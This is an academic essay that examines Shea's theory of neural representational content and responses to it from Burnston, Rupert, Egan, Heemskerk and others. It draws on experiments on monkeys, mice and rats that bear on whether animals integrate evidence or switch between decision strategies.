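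Total surface area is a weaker alternative to number here than it was for the dot animals. It correlates with the register's activity for some displays, but tones have no surface, so it can't explain what the register does across all its uses. Shea adds that a simpler system that summed up stuff without first separating it into objects would have functions concerning quantity rather than number.

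Shea allows that one vehicle can have more than one content. The worm *C. elegans* has a reflex that holds it in position when it feels pressure at the front, and this reflex would interfere whenever the worm pushed forward. The motor signal for moving forward therefore also cancels the reflex. Shea takes the signal to mean roughly "move forward" to the motor system and "I am moving forward" to the reflex, though he mentions another reading on which both are instructions. The number register differs because everything that reads it relies on the same fact, how many items there were.

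### Monkeys that judged colour or motion

A harder case comes from an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), in which macaque monkeys watched a field of moving red and green dots. The experimenters varied how many dots moved together and in which direction, and separately varied the proportion of each colour. A yellow square or a blue cross at the bottom of the screen indicated whether motion or colour mattered on that trial. The dots appeared for three-quarters of a second, and after a delay the monkey had to look at a red circle on one side of the screen or a green circle on the other to earn juice.

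Suppose the red circle was on the left, and most of the dots were green and moving left. For the same dots, the monkey had to look left if the rule was motion, but right, at the green circle, if the rule was colour.

The researchers recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Population activity varied with both colour and motion, whichever rule was in force, but only the relevant feature pushed the activity towards one eye movement or the other.

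Shea simplifies this into two vehicles. One represents the rule, with contents like "colour will earn the reward". The other varies along one dimension for whether most of the dots are red or green and along another for whether most are moving left or right.

On Shea's account, the population represents both colour and motion, whichever of them the monkey is currently judging. The monkey's task is to earn juice while the rule keeps changing, and it succeeds because its brain keeps track of both features and uses the cue to select one. A monkey judging colour could therefore misrepresent the direction of motion without choosing wrongly. Someone might object that the content should switch with the rule, so that while colour is the rule, the population represents only colour and its variation with motion is a mere correlation. Shea replies that this ignores what the variation with motion does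 when motion is the rule.

The reply is plausible but not decisive. Shea allows that a pattern of firing can change its content when the surrounding circuits change, as "barn" changes its meaning between languages. A defender of switching could say that the cue causes such a change. To resist this, Shea has to treat the cue as one more input to a single process. It isn't obvious what distinguishes an input to a process from a switch between processes.

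### Colour that reaches area MT by two routes

Shea's third case concerns how the visual system works out which way a surface is moving. He bases it on a heavily simplified version of David Van Essen and Jack Gallant's 1994 description of the primate visual system. In visual area V2, the thin stripes process colour, and the thick stripes compute the direction of motion in small patches of the scene. Area MT combines these local directions to compute the motion of whole surfaces.

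Colour information affects MT in two ways. It goes there directly from the thin stripes and helps to group patches, since neighbouring patches of the same colour are likely to belong to the same surface. It also goes to the thick stripes, where it affects the computation of local motion, and the result then goes to MT.

Suppose an animal has learned to use this system to catch moving objects. On Shea's account, the thin stripes represent some colour-related property of each patch, the thick stripes represent local motion, and MT represents the motion of a surface. These contents explain how the animal reaches in the right direction. The colour state has a single content even though it affects the reach by two routes.

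Shea thinks that an account based only on readers misses this. MT takes input from both sets of stripes, so a reader theorist could bundle the two inputs into one state that MT responds to, with a content like "an object in this region is moving in this direction". This may be true, but it doesn't explain what colour contributes or why colour information enters the computation twice. If the theorist instead treated each area as a separate reader, the colour state, like R, would have two readers with different needs. Shea avoids this problem by starting from what the whole animal achieves and asking what each component contributes to it.

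The case can only illustrate the theory, though. Shea supplied some of the details himself, and he notes that later research has changed Van Essen and Gallant's picture while confirming that visual processing runs in parallel, interconnected streams.

### How much indeterminacy is left

Shea argues that his account removes some, but not all, of the familiar indeterminacy about what the frog's prey detector represents. Like Millikan, he rules out "small black thing". Shea's reason is that the detector's correlation with small black things explains the survival of the frog's ancestors only if we add that such things were usually food. Its correlations with flies and with flying nutritious objects both explain that survival directly, and Shea accepts that nothing determines which of the two the detector represents.

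The content of the monkeys' colour state is similarly indeterminate. The state could represent that most of the dots are red, or that the display has more red overall. The state that represents the rule is indeterminate too, since the rule could concern either the majority of dots or the overall amount of colour. But if the rule concerns the majority of dots, the colour state must as well, or the explanation of the monkey's choice no longer makes sense. So the possible contents of one component can't all be combined freely with those of another.

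For this reason Shea expects systems with more interacting parts to have more determinate contents, and he thinks it right that a frog's detector should have a vaguer content than a human thought does. He leaves open whether this vagueness means that the frog's state has several contents at once or a single content for which our words are too precise.

### Mixed responses in the prefrontal cortex

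Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, uses the monkey experiment against Shea. He attributes to Shea a view he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", according to which each content in the algorithm has its own part of the brain and each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal interaction between those parts. Burnston thinks the prefrontal cortex doesn't work like this.

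His main evidence is that the great majority of the recorded cells responded to a mixture of colour, motion, the rule and the eventual choice. Mante and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which summarises the activity of many cells along a few dimensions that capture most of its variation. They then looked for the combinations of these dimensions that best tracked each aspect of the task. They could distinguish colour from motion in the activity of the whole population, but not by dividing the cells into groups.

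Two cells can together carry separate signals for colour and motion even if each cell responds to both. Suppose that one cell fires at a rate of *c* + *m* and another at *c* − *m*, where *c* depends on the colour of the dots and *m* on their motion. If *c* = 3 and *m* = 1, the rates are 4 and 2. Half the sum of the rates is 3, which is *c*, and half the difference is 1, which is *m*. Silencing the second cell would make both results 2, so the colour and motion signals would both be wrong.

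Burnston concludes that Shea's division of the system into one vehicle for the dots and another for the rule is arbitrary, because there could also be three separate vehicles or a single one with three dimensions. He finds the division into stages arbitrary too. The population always has some position on every dimension, so there is never a time when it represents the dots but not yet the choice.

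Shea's book predates this criticism but contains material for a reply. Shea allows a vehicle to be a pattern of firing spread over many cells, or even a relation between two rhythms. In one of his imaginary examples, the timing difference between the oscillations that drive an animal's two legs represents whether to speed up or slow down. The definition of UE information doesn't require different contents to be in different cells. Half the sum and half the difference could be two vehicles in the same pair of cells, as long as later processing responds to them differently.

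The steps of an algorithm also do not have to happen at different times. All four of the robot's registers have values at every moment, but *r* is an earlier step than δ because changing *r* changes δ, while changing δ directly does not affect *r* until the robot moves.

This reply works less well when the influence runs both ways, as in a network whose units feed back into one another. Shea discusses feedback using a model of how the brain chooses between actions. But in that model different brain areas carry different quantities, so the model doesn't answer the worry about mixed cells.

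Mante and colleagues built a network to model their results and trained it by feedback to make the right choices. Every unit received every kind of input. Under the motion rule, a brief pulse of motion input moved the network's activity to a new position on a line leading from one choice to the other. A pulse of colour input also disturbed the activity, but the activity then returned to its earlier position. Under the colour rule, the effects were reversed.

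So in the network, the rule selected a line and the evidence moved the activity along it. This gives Shea a causal reason, rather than one of convenience, for separating the rule from the dots. But it also helps those who think content switches with the rule. Burnston reports that the researchers concluded that the network "effectively implements two dynamical systems, one for each context". Evidence from a model is also weaker than evidence from the monkeys, whose brains may solve the problem differently.

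Burnston also discusses the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing between rewards. Some models include a stage at which certain cells compute the value of the chosen option. Hunt and colleagues (2015) found that these cells' correlation with chosen value explained nothing further once they accounted for how fast activity built up in the whole population, so the correlation appeared to be a by-product. This counts against those models, but Shea's theory easily accommodates it. If the correlation doesn't help explain how the monkey chooses, it isn't UE information, and the cells don't represent chosen value.

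Burnston accepts that there are representations. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each vehicle has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics and these effects lead to success at the task. The vehicles may overlap completely in space. Shea could say something close to this if he gave up any suggestion that each content has its own place in the brain. They would still disagree about whether there is a fact about which algorithm such a population of neurons runs. Burnston thinks that its activity may fit several algorithms equally well. If he is right, a theory that derives content from the algorithm will leave content less determinate than Shea expects.

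### Whether content needs success

Rupert (2021), in a symposium paper subtitled *Content without Function*, rejects Shea's starting point that cognitive science sets out to explain success. He argues that the field tries to explain why behaviour departs from what we would expect if nothing interesting were going on. For example, people who have read a page give written answers that correlate with what was on it, and psychologists want to know what mechanism produces the correlation. A parent may regard the answers as a success or a failure, but the explanation doesn't depend on that, just as meteorologists don't explain hurricanes as bad events.

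Much of the behaviour that psychologists study is hard to call successful or unsuccessful. For example, people refuse fudge shaped like faeces even though they know it is fudge. Someone who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it becomes more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name some furniture. One patient believes he is a great man, and another believes he is dead. Rupert expects explanations of all these cases to appeal to representations.

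Rupert considers two ways of defending Shea. Behaviour could count as successful when it achieves the person's own goals, but those goals already have content, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Biological goals such as finding food don't have this problem, but they don't explain doodling, let alone suicide. Alternatively, one could look for success in the small computations inside the brain, since any computation has a correct output. Rupert replies that the brain is noisy and often puts its functions together in the moment, so it may not be computing anything precise enough to have correct outputs.

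Some of Rupert's examples involve delusions, which Shea's theory doesn't cover because it excludes beliefs. Rupert thinks this restriction is unmotivated, because models in cognitive science combine explicit attitudes and low-level processing without separating them into levels.

A better reply is that task functions don't have to be good for anyone. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever which stimulates the reward centres in its brain. Pressing the lever becomes a task function through learning, although it doesn't help the rat survive. Addiction, which is on Rupert's list, could work similarly.

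Shea could also say that a state gets its content from the tasks it helps the system succeed at, and keeps that content when it causes something odd. The state that leads from "stamp" to "lamp" may have acquired its content when the person learned to read. Rupert doubts that Shea can say this. Shea holds that states share a content when the system processes them in the same way, and the processing in the odd cases may be too different. But Shea gives the number register a single content even though it leads to button presses in one context and slider movements in another, so "in the same way" must allow for some variation, though he doesn't say how much.

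Departures from chance also don't seem to be enough to explain misrepresentation. Imagine two monkeys in the dot experiment, one that always looks at the correct circle and one that never does. With two circles, chance is 50%, so both monkeys depart from it by the same amount. Both cases involve a correlation to explain, but the second monkey is wrong only by a standard of success. A history of learning could supply this standard, and Rupert allows that a system's history may help to fix content. He even grants that causal explanations of how robust behaviour became stable could ground content roughly as Shea describes, as long as we stop thinking of the behaviour as success.

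The two views would still differ about a creature with no history. Shea imagines a macaque assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. It reaches for grapes just as an ordinary macaque does, but he accepts that its internal states represent nothing at first. They would start to acquire content once it had eaten a few grapes it reached for, because its reaching would then have helped to keep it alive.

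## Whether scientists' interests help to settle content

On Shea's account, what a state represents is a fact about the system and its past, which scientists can discover. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks scientists partly choose what a state represents. Shea reports that her review of his book raised two objections: that his account contains a pragmatic element he hadn't recognised, and that the contents it assigns explain nothing. Both objections stem from her own view of how computational theories explain behaviour.

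### Egan's argument

One of Egan's main examples is a filter from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision, which computes how light intensity changes across the retinal image. Egan emphasises in *How to Think about Mental Content* that Marr's precise description of the filter is mathematical: it smooths the image and then takes a kind of second derivative. To illustrate the second step without the smoothing, suppose six neighbouring points have intensities 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8. The result for each of the four middle points is the sum of the values on either side minus twice the point's own value, which gives 0, 6, −6 and 0. The results change sign where the light jumps, and in ordinary surroundings such jumps often mark the edge of an object.

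The arithmetic would be the same if the six numbers were the loudness of a sound at six moments. So Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. The filter's mathematical content consists of the numbers it takes in and puts out, and it keeps this content wherever it is. Its cognitive content, such as "edge", depends on the capacity that theorists want to explain.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows, with "content" meaning cognitive content:

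1. Content explains something only if it belongs to the "theory proper", the part of a theory that is enough to explain the capacity.
2. Content belongs to the theory proper only if theories identify internal states partly by their contents, and only if some natural relation between a state and a thing determines the content.
3. Theories actually identify states by the mathematical functions they compute.
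4. Practical considerations help to determine contents, and there is probably no natural relation that picks out just one.
5. So content isn't part of the theory proper, and it explains nothing.

To support the third premise, Egan imagines a mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physical duplicate of Visua has states that vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps its owner to see what is where. The two mechanisms run the same algorithm on the same neural hardware, but scientists on Earth say that Visua represents edges, and scientists on the other planet say that its twin represents shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that both mechanisms represent "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. In Egan's story this textbook sells badly, because readers need an appendix to learn how vision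 works on their own planet. "Edge" was the better label for Visua only because it helped scientists answer questions about vision on Earth.

The frog illustrates the fourth premise. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, suggests that a theorist explaining the frog's role in its environment will probably say that its detector represents flies, while one explaining how its visual system works may prefer the content "small dark moving thing".

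Scientists can choose between contents based on their interests only when those contents meet two conditions. First, the system's states must track what they are interpreted as representing. Egan says, for example, that nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as stock prices unless the states tracked the market. Second, the system must use its states in a way that serves the capacity in question.

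Egan also thinks content is useful. She calls it an "intentional gloss" and says it shows how a mathematical theory bears on seeing or grasping, which is what researchers set out to explain. Before anyone has worked out the mathematics, a label like "edge" can guide the search for a mechanism. Misrepresentation is also part of the gloss. In dim light the filter performs the same computation as always, but a shadow may put it into the state that usually goes with an edge, so it fails at the task of seeing.

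Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, sums up her 2025 book in three claims: treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about; the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none; and attributing content is always a pragmatic matter. According to Mace and Roskies, the book applies this view to everyday talk about the mind and to perception as well as to neuroscience. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the position that talk of representations is a useful pretence.

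The second premise is the easiest to doubt. A key opens a door because it fits the lock, yet it would be the same key if the lock had never existed. So a property can explain something without being essential to the thing that has it. Egan could reply that the shapes of the key and the lock fully explain why the door opens, and that "fits" merely summarizes them. Besides the function and the algorithm, her theory proper includes facts about the environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in light at several scales usually mark a physical boundary. She and her critics disagree about whether "this state represents an edge" adds anything to those facts.

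### Several contents for one state

Egan asks what happens to content when the surroundings change. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue instead from a single state in a single situation. In their example, an experiment by Mante and colleagues, the activity of one population of prefrontal neurons tracked the motion of dots along one dimension and their colour along another. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that neuroscientists assign two contents, motion and colour, to one neural state.

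Hacohen and Vishne then argue that representation is exclusive, like marriage and unlike friendship. If a state means "red", it is wrong about anything that isn't red. A state meaning "red or moving left" would be right about green dots moving left, so it doesn't mean "red". One state can therefore have two contents only relative to two different things, just as someone might be legally married to one person in one country and to someone else in another. For a neural state, these could be two biological functions or two systems that read it. But both occur together in nature, they say, and nothing there singles one out. Researchers single one out by focusing on it, so their interests help to determine what the state represents.

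The last step seems mistaken. A marriage is valid under a country's law even when no one is thinking about that country. Likewise, "R represents area for the comparing reader" already mentions the reader, so it can be true without anyone ignoring the other reader. Hacohen and Vishne point out that if the two countries united, the person would no longer be married to either spouse. But uniting the countries would change the law, whereas two readers in one brain stay separate.

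Their first step is also open to question, because Shea could treat the two dimensions as separate vehicles in the same cells, each with one content, as in the reply to Burnston. The argument works better against anyone who expects a whole population of neurons to have a single content regardless of what reads it.

### Heemskerk's reply and the face cells

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions on explanatory content and tries to show that some contents meet them. Egan requires that a change in content change the system itself. Heemskerk takes this to mean that the change in content must affect either what the system does, such as how well it recognises faces, or how the system does it. The second includes cases where the system must adopt a different strategy to perform as well as before.

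His example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of how macaques' brains encode faces. As Heemskerk describes it, the researchers marked landmarks by hand on 200 faces from an online database. Using principal component analysis, they found 25 dimensions that captured most of the variation in shape. The first combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions captured appearance apart from shape, such as the texture and hue of the skin. Each face then corresponded to a list of 50 numbers. The researchers generated new faces by choosing these numbers at random, showed them to the monkeys and recorded how strongly individual cells fired. On average, a cell was sensitive to 6.1 dimensions.

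Cells in the middle face patches (ML/MF) responded mostly to shape, and cells in a patch further forward (AM) mostly to appearance, though each region contained some cells of the other kind. Heemskerk reverses the two in places, but the sentence he quotes from Chang and Tsao matches the description given here.

Both kinds of cell combined their inputs by taking a dot product. This means multiplying each of the face's numbers by the cell's sensitivity to that dimension and adding up the results. With one number *s* for shape and one number *t* for appearance, and sensitivities *w*₁ and *w*₂, it would be

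response = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*t*

A shape cell with sensitivities 2 and 0 gives a response of 2*s*, and an appearance cell with sensitivities 0 and 2 gives 2*t*. If a face has *s* = 3 and *t* = 1, the responses are 6 and 2. If its complexion changes so that *t* = 4, the responses become 6 and 8.

This way of encoding faces counts against the idea that each cell represents a particular individual, which some researchers had inferred from cells that respond to only a few faces. The shape cell in the example responds equally to every face with *s* = 3, so it can't single out one of them. Heemskerk also rejects the claim that these cells represent faces. Chang and Tsao gave a precise technical definition of "shape" but not of "face", so he agrees with Egan that "face" is a gloss here.

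Chang and Tsao could also reconstruct the face a monkey was seeing, with high accuracy, from the responses of about 200 cells. The two regions together must therefore contain the information needed to tell faces apart, but this doesn't show that the monkey's own brain extracts it. Heemskerk cites a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues, in which only some of the information that experimenters could decode was related to behaviour. He accepts that Chang and Tsao's hypothesis about how the brain itself decodes faces needs further testing.

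To meet Egan's demand for a natural relation, Heemskerk proposes that a state can represent only what earlier processes can discriminate and later ones can recover. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but all later neurons respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter watching the neuron could tell the two colours apart even though the rest of the animal's brain could not.

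These limits rule out many contents, but when every dot covers 2 cm², they don't settle whether the dot animals' R represents number or area. Anything that can recover "four dots" from R = 4 can recover "8 cm²" equally well.

### Whether the criterion is circular

Heemskerk argues that the shape cells and the appearance cells compute the same function, the dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. Egan could reply that 2*s* and 2*t* are different functions, just as doubling and tripling are different although both are multiplication.

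Heemskerk anticipates this reply. He says no mathematical principle determines a cell's sensitivities. Researchers find them by measuring its responses to features of faces, and the numbers wouldn't explain face recognition without those features. This is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about how internal states vary with things outside. Heemskerk objects that there are too many such facts. For example, faces usually occur with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. But researchers who vary a face's shape independently of its appearance find something more specific than a correlation, and Egan can report that finding without calling it content.

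To show that changing the content would change the system, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat, like mannequins' faces, and that each starts to emit its own sound. The cells that used to respond to shape now respond to sound, and later areas can decode the result. If the monkeys can no longer recognise faces, the change in content has changed what the system does. If they still can, Heemskerk says, they must be doing it differently, because the cells are now sensitive to sounds and the mathematical function "must change".

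But this conflicts with Heemskerk's claim that the real shape cells and appearance cells compute the same function despite their different sensitivities. If different sensitivities imply different functions, Egan can distinguish the real cells mathematically. If they don't, the imagined monkeys may still be computing the old function, and Heemskerk needs another reason to say that their strategy has changed.

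Heemskerk could say that the strategy has changed simply because the cells now process sound. But if contents help to define strategies, a change of content changes the strategy by definition. Suppose a scientist switches from saying that the frog's detector represents flies to saying that it represents food. On this definition the frog would have a new strategy, even though nothing about the frog had changed. Heemskerk could insist that only real contents count, not labels, but Egan's argument is about whether there are any real contents for scientists to discover.

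Defining strategies by their mathematical steps avoids the circle, but it supports Egan's view. Visua and its twin take the same steps and have different contents, so content can change while the strategy stays the same. The counter and the area-measurer take different steps, and Egan can accept that this explains why they choose differently when the dots vary in size. She would add that the explanation is complete without any claim about what R represents.

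### What an independent way of identifying strategies would need

Heemskerk's criterion counts against Egan only if researchers can tell strategies apart without relying on the contents in dispute. They could find out which features of the surroundings affect each step, and which later steps change as a result, without deciding what any step represents. Experiments that block one way of doing a task can provide some of this evidence.

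They would also need a fixed level of detail. Heemskerk says that a strategy has changed if scientists must reject or refine their earlier hypothesis about what a state contributes. But whether they need to refine it depends on how detailed it was. Someone who had said that the animal counts would have to revise this on learning that it adds areas, but someone who had said only that it "adds things up" would not. So scientists' interests could still affect what counts as a change of strategy, through their choice of hypothesis. The description needs to distinguish counting from measuring without treating counting from the left and counting from the right as two strategies.

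Finally, it must be possible for content to change without a change of strategy. Otherwise, we would learn nothing from discovering that a particular change of content forces a new strategy.

The mathematical steps may also be less independent of content than Egan needs. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes an electrical gate with two inputs:

| First input | Second input | Output |
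|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| Low | High | High |
| Low | Low | Low |

If a high voltage means "true", the gate computes "or", since the output is true when at least one input is. If a low voltage means "true", it computes "and", since the output is true only when both inputs are. Shagrir imagines using the gate to control an arm with sensors on its left and right. In one arrangement, high inputs represent pressure on each side, and a high output represents pressure on either side or both. In the other, low inputs represent pressure on each side, and a low output represents pressure on both. He thinks that the same gate explains the arm's movement by computing "or" in the first case and "and" in the second. If this difference depends on the contents of the voltages, and content is a gloss, then the mathematical function is partly a gloss too.

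One could instead say that the wiring makes the difference, but Shagrir notes that the same ambiguity can affect a whole system. This has led some philosophers to appeal to the environment. Egan could do the same, since her theory proper includes facts about the environment. But then the function a mechanism computes would depend on its surroundings, and its independence from them was her main reason for separating that function from cognitive content.

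Mace and Roskies raise a similar problem about identifying vehicles. They point out that researchers look for neural signals that vary with what they take to be the content. Egan agrees in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that researchers have to look for such a variable. This may be a small concession. Mante and colleagues needed to sort their trials by colour to find the colour dimension, but the proportion of red dots is a fact about the screen, whether or not anything in the brain represents it.

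### Explaining with representations before defining them

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that philosophers can understand representational explanations without first settling what a representation is. Philosophers usually assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to define that property. Richmond instead asks what the idea of representation helps scientists do, and answers that it helps them use the structure of one thing as a model of another.

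One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. Thinking of it this way suggests a mathematical function that might describe how the part works. Neuroscientists can take a similar approach to how a mouse finds an efficient route home after foraging. The distances and directions the mouse has travelled determine where home is, so neuroscientists can use the geometry of the journey as a model of the steps in the mouse's brain.

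On this view, scientists' interests determine which capacity they model, but can't make an inaccurate model accurate. For example, activity in the hippocampus correlates with an animal's location and with the direction it intends to turn. The second correlation arises only because mice tend to move to one side before turning. Richmond thinks that ordinary scientific standards therefore favour describing the activity as representing location, and that nobody needs a theory of content to reach this conclusion.

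He warns against turning his account into a definition. A good navigation program might model a mouse's hippocampus very well, but it would be absurd to conclude that the hippocampus represents the program.

Richmond is sympathetic to Egan but thinks her view faces a dilemma if she is saying what representations are. Critics argue that if being a representation is trivial, she is in effect denying that the brain has any, and if it isn't, her view is just another form of realism. Richmond avoids the dilemma by not offering a definition.

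His proposal also avoids the circularity in Heemskerk's criterion. Once large dots appear, a model based on number predicts the counter's R, and a model based on area predicts the area-measurer's. Researchers can discover this difference in strategy by testing the models, and words like "represents" can help them build those models.

The proposal is less helpful in explaining error. For Richmond, calling something a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern scientists want to model. They may ignore such departures or study them, as they do when people see faces in electrical outlets. But if an area-measurer with five young stops foraging at four large dots, one of its young goes hungry, whatever anyone wants to model. Richmond can agree that the animal has failed to collect enough food. But on his view, whether R was false, or correctly measured the area and the animal used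 it badly, depends on the needs of modelling.

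## Evidence that animals solve the same task by different strategies

Neuroscientists often say that certain neurons represent accumulated evidence. Much of the support comes from a task in which a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, judges whether they are drifting left or right overall, and looks at a target on that side. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, many neurons fire faster and faster as the monkey watches dots that favour a particular target, and the rise is steeper when the motion is stronger. A running total of the evidence would rise the same way, but an animal can do this task without keeping one. If content depends on strategy, we need to know whether the animal keeps a running total before we can say what the neurons represent.

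### Adding up, waiting and sampling once

Suppose the animal receives the motion as eight samples, positive for right and negative for left: 1, −1, 2, −4, 1, 2, 1, 1. The dots are drifting right, and the negative samples are noise.

Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, compared three strategies for using such samples. An animal that uses integration adds up the samples until the total reaches a bound in either direction. If the stimulus ends first, it chooses by the sign of the total. With a bound of 5, the total never reaches the bound but ends at 3, so the animal chooses right. An animal that uses extrema detection waits for a single sample strong enough to pass a threshold, and guesses if none arrives. With a threshold of 3, the −4 makes it choose left. An animal that uses a snapshot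 decides from one sample taken at a random moment, so it would choose right at six of the eight possible moments.

Experimenters see only the animal's choices and reaction times, so they have to infer its strategy from patterns across many trials. Stine and colleagues simulated all three strategies and found that several of the usual patterns don't tell them apart.

When the dots always appear for the same length of time, as in one common design, all three strategies produce the same S-shaped curve relating accuracy to motion strength. An animal that ignores most of the samples can match one that adds them all up if each of its samples is more reliable, and experimenters usually can't measure this reliability. Experimenters may also add a brief pulse of motion at a random time and measure how much it sways the choice. If an animal adds up all the samples, a pulse should have the same effect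 whenever it occurs. The same can be true on average if the animal takes one snapshot per trial, because the snapshots fall at different times. Extrema detection gives almost the same result if extreme samples are rare.

Integration and extrema detection are hard to tell apart even when the dots are shown for different lengths of time. Under integration, sensitivity grows with the square root of viewing time, so an animal should be twice as sensitive when it views the dots for four times as long. Longer viewing also raises sensitivity under extrema detection, because the animal has to guess less often. An integration model closely fitted data simulated with extrema detection, though it fitted the snapshot data noticeably worse.

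If the animal can respond whenever it is ready, longer reaction times for weak motion rule out the snapshot strategy, since the time of a snapshot doesn't depend on the motion. They don't rule out extrema detection, because extreme samples take longer to occur when the motion is weak.

### A design that separates adding up from waiting

To distinguish integration from extrema detection, Stine and colleagues had six people do both the variable-duration and the free-response versions of the task. A model had to explain the results of both with the same reliability per sample. They also showed the participants completely unambiguous motion and told them to respond as fast as possible. This gave an estimate of how long it takes to see the dots and move the eyes, apart from the decision.

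With these constraints, the integration model makes a risky prediction. For motion strength *C*, reliability κ, bound *B* and non-decision time *t*₀, and with no bias to either side, it gives

- proportion correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−2κ*CB*))
- mean reaction time = (*B* / κ*C*) × tanh(κ*CB*) + *t*₀

The researchers fitted κ and *B* to the reaction times and used them to predict accuracy. For the first participant, κ was 15.7, *B* was 0.87 and *t*₀ was 0.39 seconds. With these values, the formulas give a reaction time of about 1.10 seconds and 71% correct at a motion strength of 0.032, and 0.50 seconds with almost no errors at 0.512. Extrema detection fit the same person's reaction times only with a κ of 103.3, and still predicted too many errors.

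Extrema detection failed at least one test in every participant. Data from three participants fitted integration with little or no loss of information. Two others seemed to add up evidence but gradually lose it, so that a sample about 0.8 seconds old had 37% of its original weight. None of the models explained the sixth participant's data.

The results show a modest difference in strategy between people, since at least five added up evidence but some lost it faster than others. They bear on which contents are possible, but they don't directly show a difference in content, because the researchers recorded no neurons. Someone who integrates evidence has some state that follows the total, or the recent total if evidence fades. Extrema detection needs no such state, so "the evidence so far favours right by 3" would play no part in explaining the choice of someone who uses it.

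Other animals also seem to add up evidence. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* responds to the simulations with new tests that use the experimenter's control over moment-to-moment fluctuations in the stimulus. *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality* reports that mice running down a virtual corridor based their choices on several flashes, giving slightly more weight to early ones. Stine and colleagues cite this task as one that rules out a snapshot strategy. But showing that animals can add up evidence doesn't show that they do so on every trial.

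### Mice that switch within a session

Mice and rats often make mistakes even when the stimulus is obvious. Researchers usually attribute these mistakes to momentary lapses, each independent of the last. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a different explanation, that a mouse uses one strategy for a while and then switches to another.

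They analysed the choices of 37 mice that saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to indicate the side, earning water when they were correct. Their model works as follows:

1. On each trial, the mouse is in one of a few hidden states.
2. Each state has its own weights for four things: the side and contrast of the patch, a constant bias, the mouse's previous choice, and the side of the previous patch.
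3. Multiplying each of these by its weight and adding the results gives a number *x*. The probability of choosing right is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).
4. A table gives the probability that the mouse will stay in its current state on the next trial or move to each of the others.
5. A fitting procedure looks for the weights and the table that best account for the mouse's choices.
6. The fitted model then gives the probability that the mouse was in each state on each trial.

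Suppose one state has a weight of 5 on the patch and no bias, and another has a weight of 1 on the patch and a leftward bias of −2. A patch on the right at half contrast counts as 0.5. In the first state, *x* is 2.5 and the mouse chooses right 92% of the time. In the second, the same patch gives an *x* of −1.5, and the mouse chooses right 18% of the time.

A model with three states predicted held-out choices better than the independent-lapse model for all 37 mice. In most mice, one state was "engaged", with choices that depended heavily on the patch, and the other two were biased to the left and to the right. The median mouse spent 69% of its trials engaged. Across mice, the engaged state lasted a median of 24 trials, and the left- and right-biased states lasted 13 and 12. If lapses were independent and happened on 20% of trials, a run of them would last only 1.25 trials on average. Mice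 changed state within the first 90 trials in 83% of the 2,017 sessions.

The number of states is partly a modeling decision. Models with four or five states predicted the mice's choices slightly better, but Ashwood and colleagues settled on three because they were simpler to interpret. The switching between states looks less like a product of the model, because a rival model in which the weights drift gradually did worse for every mouse. Response times also differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice, although the three-state model was not given response times.

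A second group of mice judged whether a light was flashing faster or slower than 12 times a second. Four states described their choices well, including one in which they tended to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward. Most of the 27 people in another experiment also seemed to switch between states. They had two states with opposite biases, and they remained sensitive to the stimulus in both.

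Later work has looked for what drives the switches. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) uses data from the same wheel-turning task. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* describes similar switching in mice that classified sounds or striped patterns, and links it to how alert they were. A switch in strategy therefore needn't resemble a decision to try something else.

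Ashwood and colleagues' results show that mice change strategy, in the sense that their choices depend on different things at different times. But the strategies are not equally accurate, since one mouse was correct on 90% of trials when engaged and on about 60% when biased. The model also doesn't describe how an engaged mouse processes the patch, so we can't tell from it whether the mouse adds up evidence, waits for an extreme sample or takes a snapshot.

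The results also do not show that any content changes. If a state in the mouse's visual system represents a patch on the right, it can keep that content when the mouse becomes biased, even though it then has less influence on how the mouse turns the wheel. Shea thinks the monkeys' motion signal likewise keeps its content while they judge colour.

### Rats that select evidence in different ways

The mice's strategies differed in accuracy, but Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, looked for differences between rats that all did a task well. They adapted the task from Mante and colleagues' experiment with colour and motion. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of rapid, randomly timed sound pulses, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. One rule was to turn to the side that had played more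 pulses, and the other was to turn right if more of the pulses were high and left if more were low. A cue at the start of each trial indicated the rule, which stayed the same for a block of at least 30 trials.

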